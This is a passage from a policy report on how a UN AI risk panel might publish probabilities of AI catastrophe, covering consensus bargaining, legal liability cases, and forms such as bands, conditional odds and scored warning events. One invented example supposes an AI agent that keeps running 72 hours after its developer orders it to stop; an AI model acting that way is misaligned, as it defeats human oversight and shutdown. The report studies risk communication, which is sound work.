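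This effect depends on how the statement is worded. If the panel wrote that the risk was "at most" some figure, the same rule would raise that figure to 30%. Consensus lowers the number when a panel is trying to issue a warning that everyone accepts, which is how Ressa described the report, but would raise it if the panel were trying to reassure people.

Members could also negotiate a figure between the extremes. A number is easier to bargain over than a paragraph because everyone can see who is conceding and how much. People who disagree about a paragraph can often settle on a phrase that each reads differently, as Sherman Kent's board did with "serious possibility". If one member believes the probability is 1% and another believes it is 9%, they can split the difference at 5%, but neither can read that figure as their own view. Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. If the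 second member expects to meet halfway and claims to believe 15%, the compromise rises to 8% without any new evidence about AI.

A panel that refused to bargain might publish a range wide enough to include every member's estimate. With 40 members, that range would usually be very wide. If the members were a random sample of experts, the chance that all 40 estimates would fall within the middle 90% of expert opinion is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the middle 90% of the answers above zero ran from about one in a million to 37%. A range like that would barely help a government decide whether to adopt a rule, because it includes the break-even probability of almost any rule worth discussing.

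The remaining option is to leave the number out, as in the ice-sheet case. This is the easiest option to agree on, because people who think a figure is too high and people who think it is too low can both accept omitting it.

Some experts on AI risk expect that political pressure would make estimates too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists. The participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that would draw on several independent risk models. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had left it open to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that it had tended to understate how fast the climate would change. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI body to face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of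 their systems.

The worry about political pressure is reasonable, but the West Antarctic case suggests that such pressure is only part of the problem. Even without it, scientists may leave out a number they can't defend. This is not inevitable, since scientists working on climate sensitivity for the same institution still published a wide range of values.

### Agreeing on the procedure first

The members could avoid negotiating the number itself by agreeing on the procedure before collecting any estimates. They would settle the event, the date, the assumed policies, the people who will give estimates and the pooling rule, and promise to publish the result whatever it is.

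A figure produced this way could be harder to change under pressure than a sentence. No formula determines whether a panel should call a risk "serious" or "significant", so anyone can reopen the question with each new draft. But once the estimates are in, the median is simply calculated from them. A member who dislikes it has to show that someone broke the rules or ask to change the rules after seeing the result, and colleagues would notice either. IPCC authors use a similar defence when they refuse a change because it contradicts their chapters.

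Some evidence suggests that governments can accept such numbers even when they must approve a text line by line. They approved the IPCC's warning, based partly on the ice-sheet elicitation, of a sea-level rise of almost two metres. But this is only one case, and an estimate of ice loss does not single out a particular country's companies.

The main weakness is that much of the bargaining could move to an earlier stage. IPCC governments already argue over a report's outline years before they see the text, and some have opposed even a mention of fossil fuels. Members of an AI panel would know in advance that a later date and a broader definition of catastrophe both raise the figure. They could also guess some colleagues' answers, since Bengio has already made his estimate public. Still, an argument about dates is easier to settle than one about the final number, because the panel can publish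 figures for two dates.

A fixed procedure also can't protect the figure from whoever chooses the people who give the estimates. If 21 of 40 members think the risk is 1% and 19 think it is 5%, the median is 1%. If states replaced two of the 21 with people who think it is 5%, the median would become 5% without anyone breaking a rule. A panel divided into two camps should therefore publish how many members are in each.

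Members could also refuse to publish at the last moment if the result embarrassed them. Jackson and colleagues write that risk thresholds set in advance need clearer institutional procedures and simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory research does. Under a clear procedure, a panel would announce the question, the pooling rule and the publication date before anyone gives an estimate. Members could still withhold the figure, but they would have to explain why.

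## Legal exposure of scientists, panels and governments

Panel members might withhold a probability at the last moment because they fear ending up in court. Whether that fear is reasonable depends on who could face a case and for what. Prosecutors could charge a scientist over a forecast, and people harmed by a disaster could sue a government over a forecast it issued. A government or company that received a warning and did nothing could find its inaction harder to excuse. No court appears to have ruled on an official probability of AI catastrophe, so the legal risks can only be inferred from older cases.

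### The trial after the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009 a series of small tremors worried people in L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. The Major Risks Commission, a group of experts that advised the Italian government, met on 31 March to discuss them. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, had told a television interviewer, "The scientific community assures me that the situation is good." His reason was that the tremors were steadily discharging energy. Earthquake experts later called this claim invalid, according to Oskin's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

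In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge* quotes the charge that they gave "inexact, incomplete and contradictory information" about whether the tremors called for a warning. According to Physics World, the judge, Marco Billi, explained the verdict in 943 pages. He held that the defendants were guiltier because they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the civil protection agency.

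DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* (2014) explains that under Italian law the sentences could not take effect before an appeal. On 10 November 2014 the appeals court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Residents waiting outside shouted "shame", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, whose public comments were at issue.

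The defendants in the Italian earthquake trial were convicted in 2012 on the ground that they had negligently downplayed the risk, as *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (Mackinnon, 2014) reports. The article opens by describing the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which is how many people remember it. The prosecution concerned reassurance, not a published probability, and the only conviction to survive was that of the official who had said the situation was good.

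A numerical probability might have made the reassurance harder to give. If the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake that week from, hypothetically, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an official who had to report both numbers could hardly have called the change good news. But he could have left out the first number and told residents they had a 99.9% chance of being safe, which would have been true and just as reassuring.

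An AI panel would therefore take a greater legal risk by publishing a low figure than a high one. If it put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 0.1% and a minister then told the public that scientists saw nothing to worry about, the figure would look like part of that reassurance if an attack followed. The members could reduce this risk by saying in advance that 0.1% is no reason to relax precautions, and by publicly correcting a minister who implied otherwise. Billi thought the Italian scientists had been too compliant with an official's message. The higher courts did not accept that this was criminal, but the scientists took about five years to clear their names. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had warned of a "chilling effect" on researchers, which such a late acquittal does not entirely remove.

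### Immunity for UN experts

Members of the UN panel are probably much safer than the Italian scientists, who were advising their own government. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects "experts on mission", who work for the UN without being its officials. States may not arrest them during a mission or try them, even afterwards, for anything they say, write or do in the course of it. Most states have joined the Convention, although the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* shows that some did so with reservations.

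The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not mention immunity. But it places the panel "within the United Nations" and excludes UN employees from membership, which fits the Convention's category. Members work without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, but this should not affect their status. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said in a 1989 opinion that an expert's status depends on the nature of the mission, not on pay or a contract. We can reasonably infer that the 40 members qualify, though a formal statement from the UN would be better.

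The immunity belongs to the UN, so neither a panel member nor a government can remove it. Only the Secretary-General can waive it, and he must do so if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. In 1999 the ICJ considered a dispute over the immunity of Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, whom companies in Malaysia had sued for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. The Secretary-General had found that Cumaraswamy was speaking as part of his mission. The ICJ held that Malaysia should have passed this finding on to its courts, which should set such a finding aside only for the most compelling reasons.

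A panel member who explained an official figure in an interview would probably have the same protection, but might not if they gave a personal estimate. Bengio's 20% estimate of the chance of doom, for example, is not a finding of the panel. A company is also more likely to sue over a statement about its own products than over a probability for AI as a whole, so a global figure carries less of this risk than a ranking of developers.

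The International AI Safety Report seems to carry no similar immunity. Governments commissioned it, but no treaty created it and it is not part of the UN. Bengio works on both, so he could be immune for a sentence in one document but open to a lawsuit for the same sentence in the other.

The writers' actual exposure is still likely to be small. Courts are reluctant to let everyone who relies on a careless statement sue its author. In a leading 1990 English case, the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. A report on AI risk that anyone in the world can read is even less like advice to a particular client. The writers' lack of immunity would matter more in a country whose prosecutors or judges wanted to punish them.

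### Governments that issue forecasts

National governments might also publish odds, either their own or a panel's. In the United States, the government would have a strong defence if the figure proved wrong, as a case about two fishing boats illustrates.

On 21 November 1980 the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind* left Hyannis, Massachusetts, to catch lobsters on Georges Bank, far offshore. The National Weather Service had forecast good weather. By the time it issued a gale warning the next morning, the boats were already in the storm and could not turn back. Around the *Sea Fever*, winds rose above 70 knots and waves reached 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank, killing three of its crew, and a wave swept a man from the *Sea Fever*. A weather buoy on Georges Bank had been sending unreliable wind readings since September, and the government had neither repaired nor replaced it. The trial judge found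 this negligent and awarded damages to the fishermen's families.

In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit reversed the lower court's decision. The law allowing people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims about "discretionary" functions, even if officials abuse their discretion. The judges held that forecasting is such a function because it involves choices about how much to spend on buoys, computers and staff. They called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". If people could sue whenever an expert persuaded a judge that the government should have predicted better, the cost would be unlimited.

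The First Circuit distinguished the case from a 1955 one in which the Coast Guard had listed a lighthouse as working but negligently let the light go out, and a ship ran aground. The government did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had told sailors that the light was there, it had to take care to keep it lit. The court thought the Weather Service had made no such false statement of fact, because it had stopped distributing the buoy's wind data in September.

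By analogy, an American agency that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% would almost certainly not have to pay damages if the catastrophe happened. Its defense would be weaker if it announced that it had tested a model and found the safeguards working when it had not run the test. Even then, a separate exception for misrepresentation might protect it.

The judges in *Brown* also worried that liability would discourage warnings. Another appeals court had held that once the Coast Guard chose to mark a danger, it had to mark it fully, even if that took two or three buoys. The First Circuit replied that an official who could afford only one buoy might then place none. A government that had to defend the accuracy of every probability it published would have a similar reason not to publish any.

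Later courts have followed *Brown*. In a ruling on FindLaw, the Eleventh Circuit added that officials who issue weather warnings must consider the "dangers of over warning". The US Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a case in which the exception protected the Weather Service after it failed to warn swimmers of riptides. The exception therefore protects a government whether it stays silent or publishes a bad forecast, and gives it no legal reason to prefer silence or publication.

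The fishermen's families also argued that the Weather Service should have told sailors that it was no longer using the buoy's wind data, but the court held that whether to reveal the basis of a forecast was a matter of discretion too. An agency could therefore publish a probability of AI catastrophe without explaining how it arrived at the figure, and people harmed as a result would probably have no claim for damages. The exception is a rule of American civil law, so it would not have helped De Bernardinis, whom Italy tried for a crime.

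### When a warning creates a duty

A forecast can have a greater legal effect on the governments that receive it than on those who issue it. The European Court of Human Rights has twice held a state responsible for deaths after officials ignored an expert warning, and neither ruling depended on the warning including a probability.

Families in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul, had built homes below a large municipal rubbish tip. In May 1991 three experts reported to a local court that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion of methane from the waste. They warned that the damage to the neighbouring homes could be very great, and wrote, "May God preserve us." Four councils received the report, and three of them asked the court to set it aside. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse killed 39 people.

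In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to people living near a rubbish tip in Istanbul. An expert report had warned that methane at the tip could explode. The right to life therefore required the authorities to take the measures needed to protect the residents. The court treated the attempts to set the report aside as a sign of conflict between authorities, or even as delaying tactics. It accepted that courts must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on officials with limited resources, but found that a system to extract the gas would not have been such a burden.

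The second case involved a natural hazard. In August 1999 a mudslide badly damaged a dam protecting the Russian town of Tyrnyauz. The European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* says the director of the Mountain Institute, a state agency, asked for emergency repairs and an early warning system. In January 2000 his successor warned of an increased risk in the coming season and requested money for observation posts, according to the admissibility decision on Lexploria. New mudslides struck that July. Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008) gives an official death toll of eight, while the applicants counted 27. The court unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to life.

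Both warnings identified a particular place, a mechanism and an inexpensive remedy. The panels' statements about AI are much more general. Bengio said at the July 2026 launch that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A court would struggle to say what a government should have done in response. A finding that AI models could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that some companies sold the necessary DNA without checking their customers, would be closer to the methane report, even without a numerical probability.

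### The climate opinion of 2025

The European cases concern a state's duty to people under its own authority, but an AI catastrophe could start in one country and kill people in many others. The closest recent guidance on such cross-border harm is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly requested. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one was unanimous, and the American Society of International Law counts it as the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history.

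The judges relied heavily on the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, a guide to the opinion, reports that the judges met privately with the IPCC's chair and eight other climate scientists in November 2024. In the text the United Nations published, they said they would rely "primarily" on the IPCC's reports, which participants in the proceedings agreed were the best available science. They used the science to decide how much care international law requires of states. Under customary law, which binds states without a treaty, a state must act with "due diligence" to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do.

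Probability therefore matters in law, but a state's duty begins well before the probability can be estimated. The ICJ agreed with an earlier ruling that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". It also held that states must seek the scientific information needed to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. A government could not easily excuse itself by saying it had never asked for an estimate, although the judges made some allowance for states that lack the means to obtain or act on one.

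Applying this duty to AI requires several inferences. The opinion is about the environment, and a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic is a different kind of harm. But the judges traced the duty partly to a 1949 case about naval mines, in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. A lawyer could argue that the same principle applies to a state that lets a company on its territory train a dangerous AI system. The ICJ also said that states must regulate private operators. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so the responsible state would be easier to identify than with climate change, to which every country contributes.

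An AI panel's probability estimate would also carry less authority than the IPCC's findings. Governments have approved the IPCC's summaries but not the AI panel's reports, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. In a dispute about AI, governments would probably contest the panel's estimate before arguing over its legal consequences.

### What a number would add

When Guterres introduced the panel's preliminary report in July 2026, he said it was going to every government that morning. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Ressa repeated the sentence (United Nations transcript). Neither of them can decide governments' legal responsibility, but the judges in the Turkish case held that various authorities had known of the danger at the latest by the day they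 were notified of the experts' report. By the same reasoning, a court could find that governments knew of the panel's warnings from 1 July 2026.

The words already give that notice, so a number would add little. But a number could affect what a court thinks governments should have done next, and not always in the way advocates of stricter rules expect. If the UN panel had adopted the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 with slow AI progress, a government could argue that the risk was not "real and immediate". That argument would be much weaker if the panel had said 10%.

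Publishing a probability would also limit hindsight bias. After a disaster, judges know what happened, so a warning that it "may" happen can look much clearer than it did at the time. A dated 1% estimate would show them that the scientists had thought the disaster unlikely. This would be fairer to officials who had made a reasonable choice, but it would also make it harder for officials to claim that they had understood "may" to mean almost never.

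A pair of conditional probabilities would probably have more legal force than a single figure. Suppose a panel put the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by 2035 at 4% if companies sell DNA without screening their customers and 2% if they screen them. The panel would have identified a remedy and estimated its effect, as the Turkish experts did without numbers when they described the missing gas system. A government that did nothing would have to explain why screening was too expensive or why it doubted the estimate. The finding would not prescribe a policy, but governments might feel it left them less choice, which gives some of them another reason to resist it.

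### Effects on AI developers

The duties in the European and ICJ cases fall on states, and affect AI developers only through the rules states make. Developers could also be sued directly if their systems harmed people. How a panel's figure would affect such a case is untested, but American negligence law has an obvious use for it. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the reasoning behind a break-even probability, applied to a company instead of a regulator.

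Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance that AI kills a million people at 1%, and one developer is responsible for a tenth of that risk. An extra safeguard that removed a twentieth of the developer's share would prevent 50 expected deaths a year. At $13 million per death, that is worth $650 million a year, so omitting the safeguard would look negligent if it cost less than that. If the panel's figure were 0.01%, the threshold would fall to $6.5 million. But the victims' lawyers would also need the developer's share of the risk and the effect of the safeguard, neither of which a global figure provides. They would also have to prove that the missing safeguard contributed to the actual disaster.

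A judge might not let a jury hear the figure. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether expert evidence is reliable, for example by asking whether the method can be tested and how often it is wrong. A developer's lawyers would point out that nobody can answer either question for a probability of AI catastrophe. The figure might be more useful for showing that the company had been warned than for proving that the risk was 1%, but the panel's warnings in words would also show that.

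A similar issue arises for American public companies, which must disclose important risks to investors. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A company that described the risk of a catastrophic accident as "remote" would find that description harder to defend if an official panel had put the risk at 5%. It could answer that the panel's figure covers every developer's systems and that investors could read it themselves.

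That answer would not cover what only the company knows. Test results, internal forecasts and staff warnings about a particular model are better evidence of what the company's managers knew than a panel's estimate for the whole world. An official figure might still bring this evidence into a case, because a lawyer could ask the company whether its own estimate was higher or lower than the panel's, and on what evidence. If the company had never made an estimate, it would have to explain why.

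## Forms of publication between silence and a single figure

A panel that worries about courts, headlines or bargaining can still publish something more exact than "plausible" without staking its reputation on one number. It could use one or more of seven forms of publication.

### Bands of a factor of ten

The intelligence scales put almost every rare disaster in one band. A panel could instead use bands of 10–100%, 1–10%, 0.1–1% and so on, down to one in a million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar proposal by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, whose likelihood bands span orders of magnitude. Assessors choose a band by multiplying the probabilities that a dangerous AI capability exists, that someone then misuses it and that the misuse causes harm.

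Multiplying invented values of 20%, 15% and 10% gives 0.3%. If each value could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 8%, a range that covers three tenfold bands. Tenfold bands are therefore about as narrow as the evidence could support, and may be too narrow.

Regulators can work with very small probabilities when they have good data. Murray and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. AI has no comparable test record, so a panel that published a probability band would also need to say how well supported it was.

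### Strength-of-knowledge labels

One method from risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk, is to rate the knowledge behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method, with criteria from Roger Flage and Terje Aven. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, the data are reliable, experts broadly agree and the phenomenon is well understood. It is weak if it seriously fails any of these criteria.

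A careful team with scarce data would have to label its probability "weak", although its work might be better than that of a less open team with plenty of data, so the label does not show how good the assessors are. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus that probabilities with these labels are more informative and trustworthy than probabilities with other kinds of uncertainty judgement.

The labels resemble the confidence levels that intelligence analysts use, but their explicit criteria show readers which ones the evidence doesn't meet. Evidence about an AI catastrophe would fail most of the criteria, so a panel would always write "weak." The labels would be more useful for smaller questions that researchers can test, such as whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The labels also don't show whether an estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

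A panel's statement could read:

> At least one million deaths from loss of control of an AI system before 1 January 2032: between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Strength of knowledge: weak, because there are no comparable events and our members disagree about how future systems will behave. (Date and numbers invented.)

### The full spread of estimates

A panel could also publish every estimate without names or an average, so it would not need a rule for combining them. For example, a panel of 40 could report that six members put the risk below 0.1%, 11 between 0.1% and 1%, 14 between 1% and 10%, and nine above 10% (these numbers are invented).

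The spread of estimates can matter more than the median. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. The middle 90% of language models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones. The models share much of their training text, so a narrow spread among them is not always a sign of knowledge.

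### Conditional odds for a named policy

A panel that wants to inform a particular decision could publish two probabilities, one with a policy and one without it. The policy has to be specific enough for a government to adopt. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a similar pair of scenarios, "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations", but the second is too vague for a parliament to vote on.

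*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how conditional questions can work. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models acquired several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The questions concerned 2028, and participants also forecast the risk under various mitigation scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

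The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year worldwide. At $13 million per death, a measure that cancelled it would be worth about $16 billion a year. But 0.3% and 1.5% describe worlds with different AI, not different laws, so a government would mostly need the answers about mitigation. A panel could write:

> If DNA suppliers remain free not to screen their customers, the median expert gives a 3% chance that a deliberately released pathogen kills at least 100,000 people between 2029 and 2031. If every country with a major supplier requires screening from 1 January 2029, the figure is 2%. Of 40 experts, 31 think screening would cut the risk by between a fifth and a half. (All numbers invented.)

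### Scored forecasts of warning events

A panel could forecast events within one to three years that would make a catastrophe more likely, since nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe itself in time. In 2025 a group called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of the trial with its result. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

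After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen one another's forecasts. They expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the probability of an outbreak would double. They had therefore said in advance how much one piece of evidence should change their minds, which a panel could do too:

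> We give a 25% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent working outside a test keeps running for more than 72 hours after its developer orders it to stop. If this happens, we expect to double our estimate of the risk of severe loss of control. If it does not, we expect to lower that estimate by a third. (All numbers invented.)

If the estimate has a 25% chance of doubling, it must fall by a third in the other 75% of cases, because today's estimate has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates.

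*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible warning event for cyberattacks, which is the first time an AI model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had done so. In tests of two models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Testers have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and models succeed more often with more computing power. A panel that had chosen this event in January 2026 would have needed a new one by May.

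### Leaving the estimate to someone else

A panel might prefer to publish a table of break-even probabilities for several rules and let each government supply its own estimate of the risk.

Anterola and colleagues make a similar calculation for cyberattacks. Using illustrative inputs, they estimate that public access to a model that can complete the simulated attack would add about $67 billion a year in expected damage. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. The calculation does not show whether any safeguard achieves this, but auditors could try to find out.

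Mengesha and colleagues prefer crisis planning without likelihoods, but even this planning can use probabilities, because a government could give more weight to the scenarios it thinks are more likely. A break-even table would suit a government that wants to judge for itself which scenarios those are.

The panel could also commission probabilities from a separate body and cite them. Bommasani proposes a similar division of labour for scientific consensus, in which the International AI Safety Report would continue to gather evidence and NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, would organise the search for consensus. The report could then communicate the outcome. A forecasting institute or several independent modelling teams would be a more natural choice than a conference for producing probabilities. The panel would set the question and agree in advance to publish the result.

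The remaining form is a figure given to governments in confidence. Secrecy makes sense for a detailed model of a biological attack, which might help an attacker, but a probability alone would give an attacker no such help. The figure would also be hard to keep secret. If each of the UN's 193 member states independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%.

### Models that lead from capability to harm

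Most of these forms require underlying estimates. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation as a key gap in the evidence. The most developed attempts to model AI risks numerically concern cybercrime, where modellers can learn from real attacks.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, built in a project led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. One covers criminals who break into small firms, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI by multiplying four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.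 An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, such as getting into the network and then moving through it, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success.

Nine cybersecurity experts then used the IDEA protocol to estimate how these factors would change if the criminals had AI that could solve increasingly difficult test problems. A computer drew many random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of expected yearly losses. Murray and colleagues compared the losses without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with AI that could solve all the test problems.

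Small changes in several factors can combine to produce a large change in the total. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 4% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million. If AI raises these numbers to 120 groups, 60 attacks, 6% and $1.1 million, the total rises to about $475 million.

The experts thought AI would increase the losses at both levels of capability. Their average increase was above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of very bad possibilities accounted for much of the average. A language model that simulated five experts sometimes estimated an increase less than a tenth as large. The other eight risk models relied on these simulated experts, and two of them implied that the AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues partly blame the language model, which often gave narrower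 ranges than the original data justified. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

A panel could also ask experts directly for the total damage. The experts could then allow for effects the models leave out, such as criminals launching more attacks when attacks become profitable, or firms improving their defences. But each expert might imagine a different kind of attack, and nobody could see which factor they disagreed about. The panel could ask both ways and investigate any large difference between the answers.

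When Anterola and colleagues applied the approach used for ransomware to biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to set a numerical threshold. A panel could therefore use such models now for warning events in cybersecurity, but not yet to estimate the probability of a biological catastrophe.

### The 2026 workshop on risk modelling

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose 22 specialists expected the field to need several models instead of one. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which would be enough for many decisions.

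The participants also thought that many current methods give only a lower bound, because they cover only a few chosen scenarios. A lower bound can justify a precaution, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Adding detail does not always help, because most models assume that their factors are independent, and going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Because the data are so poor, the participants favoured combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude.

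Nobody can test a whole model of catastrophe against outcomes, but trials like Active Site's can test parts of it. The participants generally wanted modellers to update their estimates when important evidence arrives, not only on fixed dates. Unscheduled updates would suit the UN panel's thematic briefs better than its annual report.

The workshop participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body to compare other teams' models, but protecting it from political and commercial pressure could deprive it of the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. A smaller group of specialists might work faster but find it harder to win trust or obtain companies' data. The participants did not settle how to balance these concerns. The UN panel already has broad membership and control over its own text, so it could reasonably compare the models and leave others to build them.

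The participants supported tiered disclosure for sensitive details, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see more. They also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk before a remedy exists.

### How the seven forms compare

In the table, a rating of "good" always counts in favour of publishing in that form. A statement is checkable if someone could show it was wrong. Legal safety covers both the panel and the governments that receive its findings.

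| Form | Use to a decision-maker | Checkability | Resistance to misquotation | Resistance to bargaining | Legal safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of a factor of ten | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Full spread of estimates | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| Conditional odds | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Scored warning events | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Break-even table | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
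| Commissioned figures | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Confidential figures | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The tests do not matter equally, because a statement that is hard to misquote is still worthless if it helps nobody decide anything.

Conditional odds are the most useful form for a decision-maker because they show how much a policy would change the probability of catastrophe. Commissioned figures can be nearly as useful, since the panel can request whatever estimates governments need. Confidential figures can draw on company data that the panel could not publish. A probability band settles a decision only if the break-even probability falls outside it. The full spread of estimates shows how much experts disagree, but a government must still decide whom to believe. Warning events help a government decide when to act more than how much to spend. A break-even table shows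 how likely catastrophe must be to justify a policy, but not whether it is that likely.

These forms of publication differ in how easily they can be checked. Only statements about warning events would be clearly shown right or wrong within a few years. Anyone can redo the arithmetic in a break-even table, but its assumption about how much of the risk a rule would remove is hard to check. Another survey could confirm that a published spread reflects expert opinion. A commissioned forecaster's record on other subjects gives some indication of skill. Checking a probability band for a rare catastrophe could take centuries. Conditional odds are even harder to check, because at most one of the two conditions comes true. Nobody outside government could check a confidential figure against events.

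**Resistance to misquotation.** A band is short enough to quote in full, although a campaigner might mention only its upper end. Warning events are concrete, but a headline could misreport a 25% chance of a failed shutdown as a 25% chance of disaster. If the full spread is published, each side can quote the end it likes. Conditional odds are vulnerable because journalists often drop the conditions, as they did with the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Journalists could also mistake a break-even probability for an estimate of the risk, and they would probably attribute a commissioned figure to the UN. If a confidential figure leaked, it would reach them without its explanation.

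**Resistance to bargaining.** If a panel publishes every estimate, nobody has to concede anything. Members who distort a forecast of a warning event will soon get a bad score. Bands leave fewer values to argue over, but a borderline case would be worth fighting over because the next band is ten times as high. Governments could dispute the costs in a break-even table, but the panel could include rows for several costs. They could not edit a commissioned figure, but they could lobby over whom the panel hires and what it asks. Conditional odds require the panel to name a policy, and whoever would pay for that policy has a reason to object. The public could not tell if a government pressed for a change to confidential figures.

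A break-even table is the legally safest form because it makes no claim about how likely a disaster is. The full spread of estimates is also fairly safe, since the high ones make it hard to present as reassurance. A low band could be used to reassure people falsely, as an official did before the L'Aquila earthquake. A warning event that occurs puts governments on notice, but only of a specific danger. An outside forecaster might lack the immunity that probably protects the UN panel's members. Conditional odds can identify a remedy that a government failed to adopt, although people who want governments to act may see that as an advantage. A confidential figure could put a government at the greatest legal risk by showing that officials knew of a danger and did not tell the people it threatened.
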